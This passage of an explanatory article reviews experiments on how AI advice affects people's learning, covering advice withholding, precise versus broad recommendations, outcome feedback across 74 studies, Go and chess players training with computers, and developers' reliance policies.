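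The learning policy was much less successful. In both experiments, people who used it did not do significantly better on the final test than people who always got recommendations with explanations. In the first experiment, people with low need for cognition learned more with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy (p = 0.02). This difference didn't reappear in the second experiment, which had more people in each group but fewer practice questions (15 instead of 21).

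The second experiment also included a group who got only explanations. Buçinca and colleagues report that, among people with low need for cognition, this group learned more than the group who also got recommendations (p = 0.04). The evidence is weaker than this p-value suggests, because the statistic they report gives p ≈ 0.07 when treated as a comparison of two groups. The 2022 experiments found a larger benefit for people with high need for cognition, so the results also conflict on who benefits.

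Explanations alone also had a drawback, because people with low need for cognition made more mistakes with them when the AI was wrong. In those cases, the explanation was true but unhelpful. For example, it might say that running would make full use of someone's fitness when her goal was to become more flexible. A person could learn something correct about running from this and still choose the wrong exercises.

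Offering help only on request didn't suit everyone either. In the initial study, people with high need for cognition opened the AI's suggestion 52% of the time. Those with low need for cognition opened it only 21% of the time, which meant that many of them got almost no help.

According to Harvard's engineering school, the researchers contend that reinforcement learning could help find ways to support people's skills as well as their accuracy. So far, their experiments show this convincingly only for accuracy. Participants' impressions were also a poor guide to how much they had learned. In the second experiment, people with high need for cognition felt they had learned more with the accuracy policy than with the learning policy, but their test scores didn't differ significantly.

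### When an AI should withhold help

An AI might also withhold advice so that people keep listening to it. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, model a user who is always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The AI is always right, but the user doesn't always follow it. If *θ* is the chance that she does, it changes according to

*θ* ← *θ*(1 − *η*) after advice she didn't need

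*θ* ← *θ* + *η*(1 − *θ*) after advice that saved her from a mistake

With *η* = 0.3, a user who at first follows all the advice will follow only 34% of it after three unnecessary warnings. A driver whose car warns her every evening about the walls of her own garage may ignore its warnings in an unfamiliar car park.

In the simulations, users were right 65.1% of the time without advice and 83.6% of the time with constant advice. They did best, at 86.6%, with an AI that timed its advice by estimating how attentive they were and planning ahead. It gave advice about half the time and withheld it in familiar situations.

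The study used a simulated user who never gets better at the task, so its model covers only whether people pay attention to an AI. A system meant to teach people might need to do nearly the opposite, sometimes withholding answers in unfamiliar situations, where people have the most to learn by trying. People would then make more mistakes, which are easier to accept in a training exercise than in a real car park.

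### Exact instructions and general rules

An AI can leave part of the work to the user by making its advice less exact rather than withholding it. *Precise or Broad?* (Blaettchen and Sinchaisri) tested this with a game about driving an electric car along a motorway. At each exit, players decided whether to stop and how much to charge the battery. Precise advice gave a number, such as charging 60%, while broad advice gave a rule, such as charging enough for this stretch and the next. Both came from the same optimal plan.

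Their mathematical model shows why broad advice might leave people better prepared. While the advice is available, the chance of making the best choice is

*α* + *βe*

where *e* is the effort the person puts in. Precise advice has a higher *α* because it is easy to copy. Broad advice has a higher *β* because thinking about it pays off more, so people also put in more effort. In a later task without advice, the chance is

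*f* × [*λ* + (1 − *δ*)²*α* + (1 − *δ*)*βe*]

Here *f* is the effort the person puts into the later task, *λ* is how far that effort gets her without anything learned earlier, and *δ* is how different the new task is, from 0 (the same) to 1 (unrelated). Because of the square, the benefit of copying fades faster than the benefit of thinking as the tasks become less alike. With Blaettchen and Sinchaisri's illustrative values, precise advice prepares her better only if *δ* is below 0.125. Above that, the advantage of broad advice grows, then shrinks, and disappears when the tasks are unrelated. The model assumes that understanding carries over better than copying, so only an experiment can show whether it does.

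The first of the two studies had 90 participants and three rounds of advice, and the second had 400 participants and two rounds. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best possible). The first study's scores come from its more difficult traffic conditions.

| | Precise advice | Broad advice |
|---|---|---|
| First study, last round with advice | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| First study, longer route after advice ended | 0.62 | 0.70 |
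| Second study, last round with advice | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Second study, familiar route with changed traffic, after advice ended | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Second study, longer route after advice ended | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Precise advice clearly worked better while people had it. In the first study, people who'd had it also did better on the same route after the advice ended. They did worse on the longer route, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). The best evidence for broad advice comes from the second study, on the familiar route with changed traffic (p = 0.015).

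That comparison had only about 33 people per group, because the study split its participants among 12 conditions. The study also tested a third kind of advice, which gave the broad rule but added "assuming worst-case traffic". People who got this version later scored 0.76, not significantly better than people who got precise advice. If general rules teach people to think for themselves, it is hard to see why adding those three words would remove most of the benefit.

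Blaettchen and Sinchaisri also looked at people in the first study who had played nearly optimally with advice. After the advice ended, 76% of those given broad advice kept playing that way, compared with 55% of those given precise advice. But broad advice was harder to follow, so the people who played well with it may have been better players to begin with.

Adding a reason to precise advice seemed to help. When Blaettchen and Sinchaisri told players of a driving game why they should charge their vehicle by a certain amount, their average score on the familiar route after the advice ended rose from 0.75 to 0.87. The nutrition experiments found no such benefit from explaining recommendations. The driving explanations taught a principle that applied throughout the game: each stop adds 30 minutes, so it is better to make fewer stops. Players also saw the result of each journey, whereas people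 who used the Meal Assistant had to wait until the end to see how they had done.

### Most experiments leave little room for learning

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) focuses on whether people see outcomes. It reexamines 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. On average, people working with AI had done worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Berger and colleagues argue that this was partly because the experiments gave people so little chance to learn.

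The research team went back to all 370 experimental comparisons in these studies. Two researchers independently recorded the features of each that could affect learning, and a third person or one of the team settled any disagreements. The main feature was whether people received outcome feedback, meaning they were told the correct answer during the main task. The earlier meta-analysis had already recorded whether the AI explained its advice.

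A typical experiment among the 74 studies had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice beforehand. Only ten studies gave outcome feedback, and only three of those looked at whether people used the AI differently as they gained experience. The other seven reported averages, which would hide any improvement.

The table shows how much better or worse people with AI did than the better of the two alone, in standard deviations.

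| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| AI explained its advice | −0.31 | 0.30 |
| AI did not explain its advice | −0.14 | −0.02 |

Explanations were associated with worse results when people had no feedback and better results when they did. This may be because people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to believe. Without feedback, a fluent explanation may only make wrong advice more persuasive.

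Across all the comparisons, the data are only 2.4 times as likely if feedback makes a difference as if it doesn't (a Bayes factor of 2.4). The evidence is fairly strong where the AI explained its advice, with a Bayes factor of 21. But even there, the estimate for people with feedback is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48, and it is based on 24 comparisons from a handful of studies.

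None of the 74 studies randomly gave feedback to some people and not others. The studies with feedback may therefore have had better results for other reasons, such as easier tasks or more useful AI. The pattern remained when Berger and colleagues checked several other differences between the studies, but they couldn't check them all, and they call their results "by no means definitive".

Feedback doesn't always help people and AI work better together. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, fact-checkers working with an AI received feedback after every statement but were still barely more accurate than the AI alone.

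Even if feedback improves how well people and AI perform together, people may have learned only when to trust the AI. In the three studies where Berger and colleagues could follow people from case to case, people came to side with a better-performing AI when they had useful information about it. They understood the AI better, but researchers would have needed to test them without it to find out whether they also understood the task better.

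### Go and chess players who trained with machines

Board games come closer to such a test, because players train with computers but compete without them. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and professionals began studying with programs stronger than any human. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used one of these programs to estimate how good each move was, comparing the player's chance of winning after it with the chance after the program's own choice.

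Shin and colleagues found that professional Go players made better decisions after superhuman Go programs appeared. The players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and the improvement was associated with this novelty. The programs may have encouraged players to try moves that generations of teachers had dismissed.

The study's results call for caution because it compares periods, with no group of professionals who went without AI. It also counts a move as good if a program rates it highly, so a player could score better by memorising highly rated openings without understanding them. Memorised openings help win games, but they stop being useful once the opponent plays something unexpected.

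Chess provides a better comparison. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied the chess computers that went on sale in the late 1970s. According to INSEAD Knowledge, these became popular in the West but weren't available in the Soviet Union, which was short of microchips. This let Gaessler and Piezunka compare players in the two regions before and after Soviet players got computers too. Using data on over 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games, they found that access to computers improved people's play.

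Early chess computers were much weaker than the best human players, so they can't have helped people improve mainly by showing them perfect moves. Gaessler and Piezunka think they helped by standing in for human training partners, who were hard to find. A teenager in a small town could now practice every evening, whereas someone who has a chatbot write their report gets less practice.

The computers also limited what people learned. Players who trained with them didn't learn to take advantage of typical human mistakes, because the computers didn't make them. These players could learn only from the positions the computers gave them, just as the baker sees results only for the loaves her software chose.

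Chess and Go share several features that probably help people learn from machines. Players in training can choose a move before seeing the computer's, and they get its reply quickly. They can later return to the position where they went wrong, try something else and see what happens. Because they compete in tournaments without help, they have a strong reason to remember what they found. Pilots have similar conditions when they practise flying by hand in a simulator. But neither study tested which of these features mattered, and players who devote years to a game are unusually keen to learn.

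The nutrition experiments suggest that choosing first isn't enough. A chess player who doubts the computer's move can play it out to see why it works, but someone who doubts an AI's advice about which supplier to use usually can't go back and try the other one.

### What AI developers say about reliance

Developers have begun to set out how much reliance their assistants should encourage. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if she has said she wants to improve her abilities.

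This rule is sensible for people who know what they are giving up, but someone who hasn't noticed she is losing a skill won't ask the assistant to help her keep it.

In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on users' ties to the outside world to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The section discourages behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Those problems are different from losing knowledge or skill, so an assistant could follow the section and still write all of a student's essays.

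Anthropic introduced a learning mode for universities in April 2025, and OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT that July. Both are supposed to guide students with questions instead of just giving them the answer. Students can turn study mode off at any time, including when a problem gets difficult.

These documents and products show what the companies intend, but they aren't evidence that students learn more. The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish school trial had a similar aim but didn't measurably improve exam results. Students who choose a learning mode may be keener to learn than those who don't. So to measure the mode's effect, a developer would have to switch it on for randomly chosen students and test everyone later without AI.
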